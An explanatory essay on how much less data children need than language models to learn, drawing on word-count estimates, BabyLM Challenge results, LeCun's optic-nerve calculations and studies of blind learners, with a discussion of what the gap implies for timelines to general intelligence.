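# Human and language model sample efficiency, and what the gap says about the distance to general intelligence

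## The argument from data hunger and the steps it needs

Sample efficiency measures how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Machine learning engineers use the term to compare training methods, but it has also become central to a dispute about people and machines. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from far more text than any person could read. *Baby Scale* (2026), a study of small language models trained on the language individual children hear, reports that children receive between ten million and a hundred million words during early development, while the datasets behind modern models often hold one to ten trillion.

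Hardly anyone disputes the raw counts, but writers disagree about what the counts mean for the future of AI. Some hold that a system that needs so much data can only be memorizing, and that machines with general intelligence are therefore a long way off. Others take the same counts as proof that a much better way of learning is possible, since the human brain already has one, and they worry that somebody could find it suddenly. Still others think most of the gap would disappear in a fair comparison.

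### The terms

Before a language model processes text, a program splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's *How to count tokens with tiktoken* shows the string "tiktoken is great!" becoming six tokens, because the unusual first word breaks into "t", "ik" and "token". OpenAI estimates that 100 tokens of ordinary English make roughly 75 words. Writers on this subject often use words and tokens interchangeably. This matters little here, since the two counts differ by about a third and the gap in dispute is a factor of ten thousand or more.

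The parameters of a model are the adjustable numbers inside it. The formula for a straight line, y = ax + b, has two parameters. Changing a tilts the line, and changing b moves it up or down. A language model is a much longer formula that takes a sequence of tokens and gives a probability for every token that might come next. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 8 billion parameters and counts as small. Everything a model learns in training is stored in its parameters, which people often compare loosely to the synapses of a brain.

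Loss measures how badly a model predicts text. For a single token, it is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If "The capital of France is" is followed by "Paris", a model that gave "Paris" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 on that token. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is about 0.7, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. The model's loss on a large body of text is the average over its tokens. People aren't ordinarily scored this way, so comparing a person with a model usually requires another measure, such as a grammar test or a driving record.

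Training changes the parameters to reduce the loss. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a passage, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more likely. If the model gave the correct token, "Paris", a probability of 0.5, the adjustment raises it a little. The program repeats this across trillions of tokens.

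Post-training then shapes the pretrained model's skills with demonstrations, ratings and graded tasks. In one common form, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model makes many attempts at a problem, such as one in algebra. A program checks the answers, and training makes the model more likely to repeat the reasoning that led to correct ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that improvements in AI come increasingly from post-training techniques, but it counts among these letting a model use more computing power on each answer, which involves no new learning.

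Sample efficiency is a measure of how few examples a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. If two learners reach 90% accuracy at naming birds, one after 100 labelled pictures and the other after 10,000, the first is a hundred times as sample efficient at that level of skill. But if the first learner had spent ten years watching birds beforehand, the ratio reflects what she already knew at least as much as how well she learns. Researchers call what a learner brings to the task its prior. The ratio also doesn't measure time or electricity, since a learner could need few pictures but think about each one for a month.

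Marginal sample efficiency is how little data an already educated learner needs to acquire one more skill, as when an experienced programmer picks up a second programming language. Most everyday examples of sample efficiency are of this kind. The essay *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* notes how often people equate intelligence with sample efficiency, and lists learning to drive in a few dozen hours, working out the rule of a visual puzzle from two examples, learning a new job, and finding the trick that solves a hard mathematical problem. It also raises the question of whether these are all the same skill, since if they are not, no single number can express the human advantage.

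### Five premises

People who argue from data hunger to distant general intelligence seldom write out every step. Written out, the argument runs like this:

1. Language models need vastly more data than people do to reach comparable skill.
2. The comparison is like for like.
3. A learner that needs so much data is memorizing and does not understand.
4. A memorizer cannot become generally intelligent.
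5. No quick remedy exists.

Therefore general intelligence in machines is far off.

The other premises depend on premise 1, because without it there is no gap to interpret. Its weakest part is the phrase "comparable skill". A model trained on trillions of tokens can write in dozens of languages and answer questions about tax law and organic chemistry. No single adult can do all of that, let alone a four-year-old. Comparing the model's total input with the child's therefore means comparing learners who acquired different skills. The premise is safest when it concerns one skill at one level, such as basic grammar.

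Now suppose that premise 1 holds but the comparison is unfair. Perhaps the person started with knowledge that the model had to build from nothing, or took in a great deal through eyes and hands that a word count leaves out. The counts would stay exactly as they are, but they would no longer show that the model has the worse method of learning. That conclusion falls, and so does any inference from the poor method to memorizing. (Models might still be memorizing; one would have to show it some other way.)

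*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) treats the data gap as a difference in kind, relying on AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills, relative to its priors and experience. The same passage treats any comparison of human and machine tokens as only illustrative, because web text is not speech addressed to a child and because children also learn through their senses and from people who respond to them. This caution is hard to reconcile with the claim that the gap is a difference in kind. Chollet's definition includes priors, so nobody can infer a learner's efficiency from a token count without first establishing what those priors are.

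Some of the gap may nevertheless come from the learner. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) reports that children learn more words from each additional unit of language than from the one before, while language models do not. The paper studies early vocabulary and offers this difference as a possible explanation of the gap, so it gives premise 2 only limited support. *Baby Scale* lists the models' design and the nature of their training and data as likely causes.

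Premise 3 is the step from how much data models need to what kind of learning they do. A student who needs ten times as many exercises as a classmate may still master algebra. If models are like that student, their need for more data is a drawback, possibly a very large one, but it doesn't show that they have only memorized text.

Premise 4 depends heavily on the definition of "generally intelligent". Here it means able to learn and perform across roughly the full range of human cognitive tasks. A looser definition requires only performance. Premise 4 could well be false under that definition, because a system might cover most of the range with an immense stock of patterns, and so even proof that it memorizes would not rule out general intelligence. A stricter definition requires the system to learn from as little data as a person does. A data-hungry system then fails by definition, without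 any need to show that it memorizes.

*AI Learning Efficiency*, an undated post on a Wellesley College computer science site, takes this shorter route. It argues that a system that is bad at learning probably does not deserve to be called a general intelligence, because the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence. On this view, the system's intelligence stays narrow whatever it can do. The argument is tidy, but its conclusion is limited, because a system could fail the strict test and still do most office work or break into computer networks.

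Premise 5 is the only one about time. Without it, the earlier premises could still be true, and today's models could be poor learners, perhaps mere memorizers, that will never become generally intelligent. But it would not follow that general intelligence is far off, because a different kind of system might appear next year. *AI Learning Efficiency* stops short of this premise. It says that fundamental breakthroughs must come first, that larger language models will not supply them, and that investment in those models is drawing researchers and resources away from work that might, but it gives no date. It adds that a system that really learned efficiently would not need larger data centres. The remark is meant as a criticism of the AI industry, but someone worried about sudden progress could equally cite it.

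### Who concludes what

Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts the whole argument. Bouchard uses the strict sense of general intelligence, in which a machine must be able to learn from as few examples as a person. Bouchard concludes that general intelligence is far away because current systems cannot do this, more data and computing will not make up for it, and nobody knows how to close the gap.

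Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would work like a brain, agrees with much of the diagnosis and also expects that language models will never reach general intelligence. But he takes the human brain as proof that a far better learning algorithm exists, and he thinks that once someone finds it, the change could be sudden and need only modest hardware. Neither writer knows what the missing method is, but Byrnes sees that as a reason to expect little warning, rather than as a sign, as Bouchard does, that general intelligence is far off.

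In *Dissolving the Deep Learning Sample Efficiency Gap*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, Samuel Knoche rejects what the two have in common and denies that the gap shows current methods lack anything fundamental. He argues that the most dramatic ratios compare an educated human to a network that starts from random numbers, a child with five senses to a model that has only text, or a large brain to a small network. He thinks known techniques could close most of the remaining gap, usually by using more computation. Knoche therefore mainly attacks premise 2. He also denies premise 5, but in a very different way from Byrnes, because the remedies he has in mind extend current practice.

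Byrnes objected in the comments that Knoche had partly misread him. Knoche had used one of Byrnes's diagrams to illustrate the contrast between a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice and the vast training data of self-driving cars. Byrnes agreed that this contrast is unfair, because the teenager also has a life's experience. He had meant that no algorithm known today could learn from something like a childhood of varied experience, then practice driving for thirty hours, and drive as well as a person. He also denied that he and Bouchard had reached "nearly opposite" conclusions, as the post first said, because their conclusions seemed compatible to him. Knoche conceded that the wording was poor and changed the sentence to say that the two agree on the missing ingredient but differ over what it means for risk and timelines.

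After this exchange, Knoche and Byrnes disagree less than the title of the post suggests. Knoche grants that general intelligence does not exist yet and that "a few algorithmic ideas" are still missing, but he expects those ideas to resemble the methods already in use. They disagree partly about how new a missing idea has to be to count as fundamental.

Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), published in the same month, gives the fullest defence of the gap as a real difference between learners. Patel, who hosts a podcast about AI, rejects attempts to explain the gap away by evolution, the senses or brain size, and concludes that humans are "on a different scaling curve altogether". (A scaling curve, or scaling law, relates a model's loss to its number of parameters and its amount of training data.) He also doubts that training has become much more sample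 efficient in recent years, and credits most of the models' progress to more and better data. Patel therefore firmly supports premises 1 and 2. He does not draw Bouchard's conclusion, though, because a company can train a model at absurd expense and spread the cost over billions of uses, so the gap need not stop machines from taking over a lot of work.

These positions matter for safety because each implies a different amount of time to prepare and different research to monitor. If Bouchard is right, researchers probably have many years to work out how to control a machine with human-level general intelligence, although narrower systems could do harm before then. If Byrnes is right, the dangerous system would come from a line of research other than language models, so people monitoring language models could miss its arrival altogether, and governments that supervise only the largest data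 centres would be supervising the wrong thing. If Knoche is right, the giant training runs are still the ones to monitor, because better learning will continue to require more computing.

According to Patel, the leading AI companies plan to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. In his view, when general intelligence arrives depends on whether systems that learn so inefficiently can invent one that learns efficiently, a question he leaves to a later essay.

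## How much language people and models take in

Published estimates of how much more language a model takes in than a person range from about a thousand times to about a million times. Most of that spread comes from differences in which person and which model are compared.

### Counting a person's words

Nobody has recorded every word a child hears, so researchers extrapolate from samples. The psychologist Michael Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, takes about a million words a month as a soft upper limit on the speech around a child. That gives 60 million words by the age of five and a little over 200 million by twenty. Someone who also reads two or three books a week, at 100,000 words a book, takes in at least ten million more words a year, so a twenty-year-old who has read like this since childhood could have taken in 400 million in total.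 Children who grow up with little speech around them hear perhaps 100,000 words a month, or 6 million by the age of five, and about 30 million by twenty if they never read.

Estimates for American children fall between these limits. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 3 to 7 million words a year, citing Gilkerson and colleagues (2017) and an older study by Hart and Risley. At that rate a child hears 36 to 84 million words by age twelve, which the paper rounds to "up to 100 million".

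In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, though he gives no source for this rate. With sixteen waking hours a day, that makes nearly 12 million words a year and about 200 million by adulthood, which matches Frank's upper limit almost exactly.

### Counting a model's words

Developers know how much data they train their models on, but Frank notes that many companies keep the figure secret. He gives 500 billion tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3, which came out in 2020. Wilcox and colleagues give 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3. Alibaba reported about 36 trillion for Qwen 3 in 2025. Patel's own estimate for today's frontier models is tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens.

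The table below shows how many words the model processed for every word the person took in, counting each token as three quarters of a word.

| Person (words taken in) | GPT-3, 0.5 trillion tokens | Llama 3, 15 trillion | Qwen 3, 36 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old who hears little speech (6 million) | 60,000 | 1.9 million | 4.5 million |
| Five-year-old who hears a lot (60 million) | 6,000 | 190,000 | 450,000 |
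| American twelve-year-old (100 million) | 4,000 | 110,000 | 270,000 |
| Twenty-year-old, speech only (200 million) | 2,000 | 56,000 | 140,000 |
| Twenty-year-old who reads a lot (400 million) | 900 | 28,000 | 68,000 |

The largest ratio is about 5,000 times the smallest. The choice of person accounts for a factor of nearly 70, and so does the choice of model. Tokenization matters much less, since a different tokenizer can change the ratio by a factor of about 1.5. Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, count roughly 13 million tokens for every ten million words, while *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) lists 19.5 million tokens for a corpus of ten million words, most of it speech and simple prose.

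The table helps explain the well-known figures. Patel's "close to a million fold" holds only at the top of his range, with 200 trillion tokens divided by 200 million words. With 20 trillion tokens, the same method gives 100,000. Frank's gap of three to five orders of magnitude was fair in 2023, when the largest corpus he could cite held 3.6 trillion tokens, but Qwen 3's corpus is ten times as large. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition in training models on little text, say that DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla saw well over 10,000 words for each one a thirteen-year-old has heard. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge*, an article by a participant, gives a ratio of a thousand for a corpus of a trillion words. That looks like a mistake, because a trillion divided by the competition's hundred million words is ten thousand.

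A recent open model is trained on roughly a few tens of thousands of times as much language as an adult who reads has taken in. For a child, the ratio is a hundred thousand to one or more.

### Why the raw ratio misleads

All of these ratios compare learners with different skills. Llama 3's corpus, for example, contains text in dozens of languages, as well as computer code, which Wilcox and colleagues put at 17% of the total. The code alone comes to about 2.5 trillion tokens, thousands of times the amount of language a person hears and reads by the age of twenty.

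A learner may receive more language than it needs for a particular skill. A model may have learned English grammar from the first thousandth of its corpus and other things from the rest, so the size of the corpus doesn't show how much text grammar requires. Finding that out requires training a model on a limited amount of text and testing its grammar.

Frank also points out that researchers often give models complex reasoning tasks but give children simple ones with a lot of support, so part of the apparent gap could come from the tests. He doesn't think this can explain all of it. Adults pass most of the tests that developers set for models without having read a trillion words.

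### A competition with a word limit

The BabyLM Challenge is the closest thing the field has to a controlled test of sample efficiency. Since 2023, its organisers have invited teams to train a language model from scratch on at most 100 million words, or ten million in a harder track. Teams may choose the network design, the training method and even the text.

The organisers supply an optional corpus. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third round's version, which had 100 million words. Transcripts of conversations with children supplied 29 million of them, children's stories 26 million, film subtitles 20 million and the simplified English edition of Wikipedia 15 million. The rest came from adult conversation. This mix is much closer to what a child takes in than text scraped from the web is, though no child takes in exactly this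 mix.

Each model then took several tests. The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The two sentences in a pair differ in one grammatical point, as in "The keys to the shed are missing" and "The keys to the shed is missing". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE is a group of tasks about meaning. In one of them, the model has to judge whether one sentence, such as "Some boys play sports", follows from another, such as "Three tall boys are playing soccer". Because models trained on so little text can't reliably pick up a task from a prompt, the organisers first trained each one further on labelled examples. EWoK tests elementary knowledge of the world by changing the situation a passage describes and checking whether the model's choice of plausible continuation changes too.

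Teams submitted 32 models to the 2025 round. Some of them scored about as well on BLiMP, a test of basic grammar, as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. The Llama model was trained on trillions of tokens, many thousands of times as much text, but the extra text gave it almost no advantage on this test.

The other results were weaker. Every entry fell short of the human score on GLUE, and EWoK scores ranged from about 50%, the score expected from guessing, to the mid-fifties. Charpentier and colleagues also gave an award to a paper by Askari and colleagues on pragmatics, which concerns what speakers mean beyond what they literally say. The paper tested whether models can detect when a speaker breaks an ordinary rule of conversation, for instance by giving an irrelevant answer. Models did better with more training text, but those trained on 100 million words still performed well below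 children.

More text did help overall. The organisers' reference model was GPT-BERT, the previous year's winner, which learns both to predict the next word and to fill in hidden ones. Its best average score on the language tasks rose from 57.3 with ten million words of training text to 63.0 with 100 million. No entry in the 100-million-word track beat 63.0, and the track's winner on language tasks scored 58.4.

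### How much grammar is really there

Wilcox and colleagues, several of whom help to run the competition, concluded from the first round that a network can learn robust grammatical generalizations from a human-sized corpus. The best models scored a few percentage points below people. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026) reviewed several rounds and related experiments in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* and were less impressed. The best BLiMP scores they found came from GPT-BERT, which scored 81% when trained on ten million words and 86% when trained on 100 million. They take about 90% as the human standard, roughly the rate at which an individual rater agreed with the test. When BLiMP's creators pooled their raters' votes, the pooled answers agreed with the test 96% of the time.

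The larger shortfall is in rarer constructions. To turn "The dog that is barking is hungry" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front. Moving the first "is" would produce nonsense, though that rule would work for most of the simple sentences a child hears. Bazin and colleagues report that GPT-2, an older and simpler design than GPT-BERT, did barely better than chance on such questions, regardless of which text it was trained on or how much, up to 100 million words. On a wider test of such constructions, it scored 65% after training on ten million words. According to studies that Bazin and colleagues cite, children process syntax much as adults do by age five, when they have heard about 50 million words.

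I would not call this a contradiction between the two groups.

Wilcox and colleagues describe agreement, word order and the other everyday rules that BLiMP mostly covers, while Bazin and colleagues describe constructions that a child rarely hears. Models learn most of what they learn about common grammar in fewer than ten million words. So far, models that fail on the rare constructions after ten million words tend to fail after 50 or 100 million as well.

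The kind of text has mattered less than many researchers expected. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of talk with children got the same score on BLiMP, a test of grammar, as models trained on the same amount of Wikipedia, although Frank worried in 2023 that even the best network might fail without coherent, interactive talk about the here and now. Bazin and colleagues read the equal scores as a sign that networks and children learn differently, since children grow up around speech, not encyclopedia text.

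### Why easy text, pictures and teachers helped so little

Curriculum learning, the most popular idea in the 2025 round, means giving a model easy text first and harder text later. Teams have ranked text by sentence length, variety of vocabulary and grammatical depth, but none of these orderings has brought a consistent gain, probably because they measure what people find difficult. The Transmitter describes a partial exception from 2024, in which a team had its model practise on hidden nouns and verbs before other parts of speech and saw a clear improvement in several languages. Orderings based on the model's own progress have done better. The 2025 winner on language tasks in the ten-million-word track learns by filling in hidden words, and its training increasingly concentrates on the words it still gets wrong. This is also a curriculum, but it can't be written in advance because it depends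 on the model's mistakes during training.

The image-text track had only one entry in 2025, and it scored below the organisers' own reference models, which averaged about 55 on the language tasks. That was the same as a plain GPT-2 trained on text alone and well below GPT-BERT. The rules probably explain part of this. Half of the 100 million words were image captions, from which models learn less about language than from stories and conversation. Teams also had to use ready-made image representations, which Ganescu and colleagues argued at the workshop may have limited the models. A paper in the *Proceedings of the First BabyLM Workshop* also found that image-text models do worse on language-only tests, and tried to reduce the deficit by blending their parameters with those of a text-only model. These results come from training on captioned photographs under a word limit, so they are weak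 evidence about what a child gains from seeing.

In the interaction track, a small model could learn from a larger one, such as a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The teacher could correct or score the student's sentences, but the student had no access to the teacher's internal probabilities, and every word the teacher wrote counted towards the student's 100 million. The winning team had its student continue stories and rewarded it for coherence, readability and creativity. The student averaged 54.4 on the language tasks, against 54.1 for the organisers' reference model in that track and 63.0 for GPT-BERT, which had no teacher. A score carries much less information than a page of good text, and a student that writes badly gives its teacher little useful text to respond to. Another obstacle, according to *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), was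 that models trained on the competition's corpus sometimes produced hate speech in conversation with the teacher. The organisers have since cleaned the corpus and merged both tracks into the text-only ones.

### Reading the same text many times

In the first two rounds, the limit applied only to the size of the corpus, and teams could train their models on the same text as often as they liked. The first winner made hundreds of passes. Wilcox and colleagues found that most of the benefit came in the first twenty, but twenty passes over 100 million words still add up to two billion words.

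In 2025 the organisers capped the number of words a model could see in training, counting repeats, at a billion in the larger track and 100 million in the smaller one, usually ten passes through the data. They said they did this because children don't hear the same sentence hundreds of times and because unlimited passes favoured teams with more computers. After the change, Charpentier and colleagues no longer saw a strong link between computing power and scores in the text-only tracks.

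The cap also affects how the results compare with the counts at the start of this section. A model in the larger track may process a billion words, more than twice what Frank allows for a twenty-year-old who reads a lot. Only the smaller track limits a model to a child's total exposure, and it does so with a tenth of the variety. Bazin and colleagues object that even ten passes give the model an advantage over an infant, who hears everything once. The organisers reply, correctly, that people go back over what they have heard in memory, but nobody knows how many passes that equals.

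### The 2026 round

ACL's *The 2nd BabyLM Workshop* lists the latest workshop at EMNLP 2026. The conference is in Budapest, and Gul and colleagues date it to 24–29 October. The scores below come from public leaderboards and papers from the months before it, so they show how the entries stood before the judging.

*Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading entries in the ten-million-word track as of 8 September. They scored 67% to 73% on BLiMP and 50% to 56% on EWoK. On GlobalPIQA, which tests knowledge of everyday physical actions, they scored 36% to 41%, where guessing gives 37.5%. The entry with the highest overall average came from Qiushi Engine, an AI system that planned and ran the research itself. It led the best outside entry by less than half a point.

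The 100-million-word track looked a little better. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best English BLiMP score on 6 May. GPT-BERT had earlier reached 86%. The cap on passes may explain the lower score, but the organisers had also rewritten the testing software. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) report that one of their models had the track's highest EWoK score when they wrote. Their network handles the relations between words separately from the words themselves.

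A new track covers English, Dutch and Chinese. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) beat their baseline on this track by 11 points with a larger model, a vocabulary of single characters, and text that a large language model had summarized and translated. The result is hard to use as evidence about human-sized input because the model that rewrote the text was trained on a vast corpus.

### What a child's ration of text can teach

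The gap in the table almost disappears for everyday grammar. Networks of the same general kind as those behind commercial chatbots learn most of it from 10 million to 100 million words, about what a child hears. Even if each repeated pass over the text counts as new words, the networks need perhaps ten times as many words as a child, not a hundred thousand times as many. This result weakens the case for citing the raw ratio as proof that these networks can't learn language efficiently.

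Models trained on small corpora do worse on knowledge and reasoning than on grammar. No model in the 2025 round reliably learned the world knowledge that EWoK tests from 100 million words, and the leading ten-million-word entries of 2026 still scored close to chance. Gülbahar and colleagues found a similar split when they varied model size. Grammar scores soon levelled off as models grew, while scores on a test of the properties and categories of things kept rising, especially when the models were trained on more text. They suggest that this second kind of test depends more on storing associations from the corpus, and a small corpus contains fewer of them.

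We can't measure the gap for these skills from the competition's results. With the methods teams had tried by 2025, 100 million words were not enough. Large commercial models have learned a great deal from trillions of words, but the amount needed could lie almost anywhere between those figures. A five-year-old may also have learned from something other than words that a cup falls when dropped.

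## What children's senses and actions add

A count of words leaves out almost everything a small child takes in. Yann LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who helped develop modern neural networks, has estimated how many bytes reach a child's brain through the eyes. By his first estimate, a four-year-old has received far more data than the largest language model.

### LeCun's calculation

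LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, started from the two optic nerves, which have about 2 million fibres between them. He assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years, or 57.6 million seconds, so the sum is:

2 million fibres × 10 bytes a second × 57.6 million seconds ≈ 1,150 trillion bytes

LeCun's estimate for the child is 1,150 terabytes. For the language model, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or 20 terabytes. By this count, the child receives more than 50 times as much data and passes the model's total after about 300 waking hours, roughly the first month of life. In an interview that spring, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he concluded that most of our knowledge comes from observing and interacting with the world rather than from language. If so, the usual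 comparison has the gap backwards, because the model learns from less data than the child.

LeCun (2025) lowered his estimate of the rate to 1 byte a second per fibre and raised the corpus to 30 trillion tokens (about 20 trillion words) at 3 bytes each. This gives the child about 110 terabytes and the model 90, so the child now receives about a fifth more data than the model, rather than fifty times as much. LeCun (2026) repeats these numbers in *World Models* and still concludes that the child has seen more data.

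### How much a nerve fibre carries

The lower rate agrees with a measurement by Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) in *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*. They played short films of natural scenes to guinea pig retinas, 60 to 100 times each, and recorded the electrical pulses of the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. Pulse patterns that recurred at every showing carried information about the film, so they subtracted the variation between showings as noise. They found that cells sent between 6 and 13 bits a second, depending on their type. The whole nerve, with about 100,000 fibres, sent 875,000 bits a second, or roughly one byte per fibre. Koch and colleagues did not record from human eyes, but they estimated that a human eye, with about a million such fibres, sends data about as fast as an Ethernet connection.

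LeCun's original figure of 10 bytes a second is closer to the most a fibre can carry. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that very strong stimuli can drive a fibre to 50 pulses a second, at about 2 bits a pulse, which makes 100 bits, or about 12 bytes, a second. Ordinary scenes produce far fewer pulses.

The table below starts from the 2024 figures and changes one assumption per row, keeping the earlier changes. Knoche proposed these corrections in an appendix to his post and calculated them for a twelve-year-old.

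| Change | Child's visual input by age four | Text corpus | Child's input ÷ text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (LeCun's 2024 figures) | 1,150 terabytes | 20 terabytes | 58 |
| 10 bits a second per fibre, not 10 bytes | 144 | 20 | 7 |
| 40 trillion tokens, as for Meta's Llama 4 Scout, not 10 trillion | 144 | 80 | 1.8 |
| Two eyes count as 1.2 eyes, because their views overlap | 86 | 80 | 1.1 |
| Text counted at 4 bits of information a token, not 16 bits of storage | 86 | 20 | 4 |

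The rate per fibre has the largest effect, changing the result by a factor of eight. The larger corpus and the different way of counting text each change it by a factor of four, but in opposite directions. Age also matters, because a twelve-year-old has been awake about three and a half times as long as a four-year-old. Knoche's final ratio for twelve-year-olds is about 15.

The most important number in the table is poorly known. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* cites rates from about 2 bits a second, for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light, to 21 for one group of guinea pig cells. Across that range, the third row's ratio varies from 0.4 to 4, so we can't tell whether a four-year-old has received more bytes than a large model.

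### Why bytes are a poor measure of experience

Even an exact count would not settle much, because a file's size differs from the amount of information in it. A file containing the letter "a" a million times takes up a megabyte, but five words describe it completely. English is also predictable, though much less so. Each character carries about one bit of information, which is why the last row of the table lists the text at a quarter of its stored size.

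A child's view is even more repetitive. A baby in a high chair sees nearly the same kitchen from one second to the next, and again at breakfast the next day. Neighbouring fibres also respond to overlapping parts of the scene. Koch and colleagues treated every cell as independent, although they knew the signals are partly correlated. The last row of the table therefore removes the repetition from the text but leaves much of it in the child's view, which favours the child.

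The answer also depends on where in the visual system one measures the data. According to *The restless brain*, about 10 billion bits a second arrive at the retina, 1 million leave it, and 10,000 reach the visual cortex's input layer. At 10,000 bits a second, a four-year-old has taken in 72 gigabytes. The text corpus in the last row holds nearly 300 times as much.

Zheng and Meister measure how much information people use when they act on what they perceive. An expert typist handles about 10 bits a second, and champions at memorizing packs of cards or strings of binary digits are within a factor of two of that rate. A person who absorbed information at a champion's rate for a hundred years, without sleeping, would acquire less than 4 gigabytes. By age four, 10 bits a second adds up to 72 megabytes. The model's figure is almost 300,000 times larger, about the same ratio as in the raw word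 counts. But this comparison is unfair to people because it counts only what they use or remember, while the model's figure includes all of its training text, most of which it will never reproduce.

Zheng and Meister use an experiment on kittens to answer the objection that children absorb a great deal without noticing. The kittens grew up surrounded by vertical stripes, and their brains adapted to a world in which edges covered a range of about 40 degrees instead of 180. Zheng and Meister calculate that this adaptation required only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a good argument that the general statistics of a scene take few bits to describe. It doesn't show how much looking it takes to discover them, which is what matters for sample efficiency. It also doesn't cover particular knowledge, such as what a giraffe looks like.

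LeCun answers the complaint about repetition by arguing that video is more redundant than text but that self-supervised learning needs this redundancy, as Le (2025) summarizes in *Model Distillation*. In self-supervised learning, a network learns to predict hidden parts of its data from the rest, and LeCun is right that it could learn nothing from a film in which each frame was unrelated to the last. But the same redundancy means that a child's thousandth hour in the kitchen adds much less than the first, so a byte count overstates how much new information a child receives over a long childhood.

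Today's leading models also train on images and video, and Byrnes points out that a fair comparison with sighted people would have to include that material. He doesn't know how many bytes it would add, but guesses a lot. V-JEPA 2, a video model LeCun discusses in his lecture, trained on a million hours of video, more than 60 times as many hours as a four-year-old has been awake. Yet in the same lecture LeCun asks why AI still can't clear a dinner table, which he says any ten-year-old can do without being taught. A lack of video can't be the whole reason. LeCun proposes a different kind of network, one that predicts the important features of a scene and ignores unpredictable details.

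### People who cannot see or hear

Some people never receive most of this data. Byrnes estimates, from memory, that vision supplies more than 99% of the data the senses send to the brain, and that vision and hearing together supply more than 99.5%. Yet he thinks deafblind people and people born blind are about as intelligent and capable as anyone else, except at tasks that depend directly on the missing sense. He wants charts that compare sighted children with language models to include both groups.

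If his percentages are right, a blind four-year-old has received at most about 1.5 terabytes, and a deafblind one about 0.7. Llama 4 Scout's 80 terabytes of text is more than 50 times the first figure and more than 100 times the second, so the rough parity in the table would not hold for these children. Knoche, however, guesses that the other senses together might double the visual total, in which case a blind child would still receive about half as much data as a sighted child. Neither writer offers a measurement, and their guesses differ by a factor of about a hundred.

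The human evidence is stronger for blindness than for deafblindness. Many people blind from birth work as lawyers, programmers or musicians. Helen Keller, the most famous deafblind person, could see and hear normally until she was nineteen months old.

Blind people's abilities show that a learner doesn't need a hundred terabytes of visual input to become generally intelligent. Sight also can't explain why a blind adult needs so few words. Sighted children may still learn a lot by looking, as long as blind children can learn the same things in another way.

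Touch is the obvious candidate for what a child's senses add beyond language. A blind child can feel that a cup is solid, push it off the table, hear it break and ask an adult what happened. She learns the layout of a room by walking through it. These experiences amount to few bytes, but they are directly about how objects behave, and a model trained only on text has none of them. We can't tell from blind children whether such experiences are necessary, because no child grows up without touch, movement and other people.

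Language can also make up for a good deal of missing sight. Zheng and Meister describe implants meant to restore vision by sending camera signals to cells in the retina. After decades of work, all the patients remained legally blind. Zheng and Meister instead recommend a device that describes in words which people and objects are where, since that is most of what a person would take from the scene. The device works because its user already knows what a chair is, so it doesn't show that someone could learn about chairs from descriptions alone.

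Deaf children who have no access to sign language in their early years often have lasting difficulty with grammar, although their sight is normal. By LeCun's method, they have lost less than one per cent of their input, on Byrnes's estimate. Lacking early access to language can evidently harm a child's later command of language more than lacking sight, which supplies nearly all the bytes.

### What networks learn from a child's point of view

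Researchers can test what sight contributes by training networks on video from cameras worn on children's heads. The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of this video, recorded from three children when they were between about six months and two and a half years old.

Orhan and Lake (2024), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, used it to test how much a network could learn without built-in knowledge of objects, people or places. They built little into their networks beyond the assumptions that images have parts within parts and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Their most successful method trained a network to represent two altered versions of the same frame alike, without labels for what the frame contained.

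The researchers then froze each network and trained a simple classifier on top of it, using labelled pictures, to test what it had learned. After training on about 200 hours from one child, the best network reached 70% of the score of an identical network trained on ImageNet, a large and varied collection of photographs. An untrained network reached 19%. The child-trained network grouped dogs with dogs and vehicles with vehicles. It could roughly locate objects in a picture but was worse at separating them from their background. A related network that completed half-hidden pictures usually got the colour, texture and rough outline right but did less well on finer details.

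Results for the other two children were similar. Combining video from all three children, who lived in similar homes, raised the score by only half a percentage point, even though it gave the model more than twice as much video as any one child's recordings.

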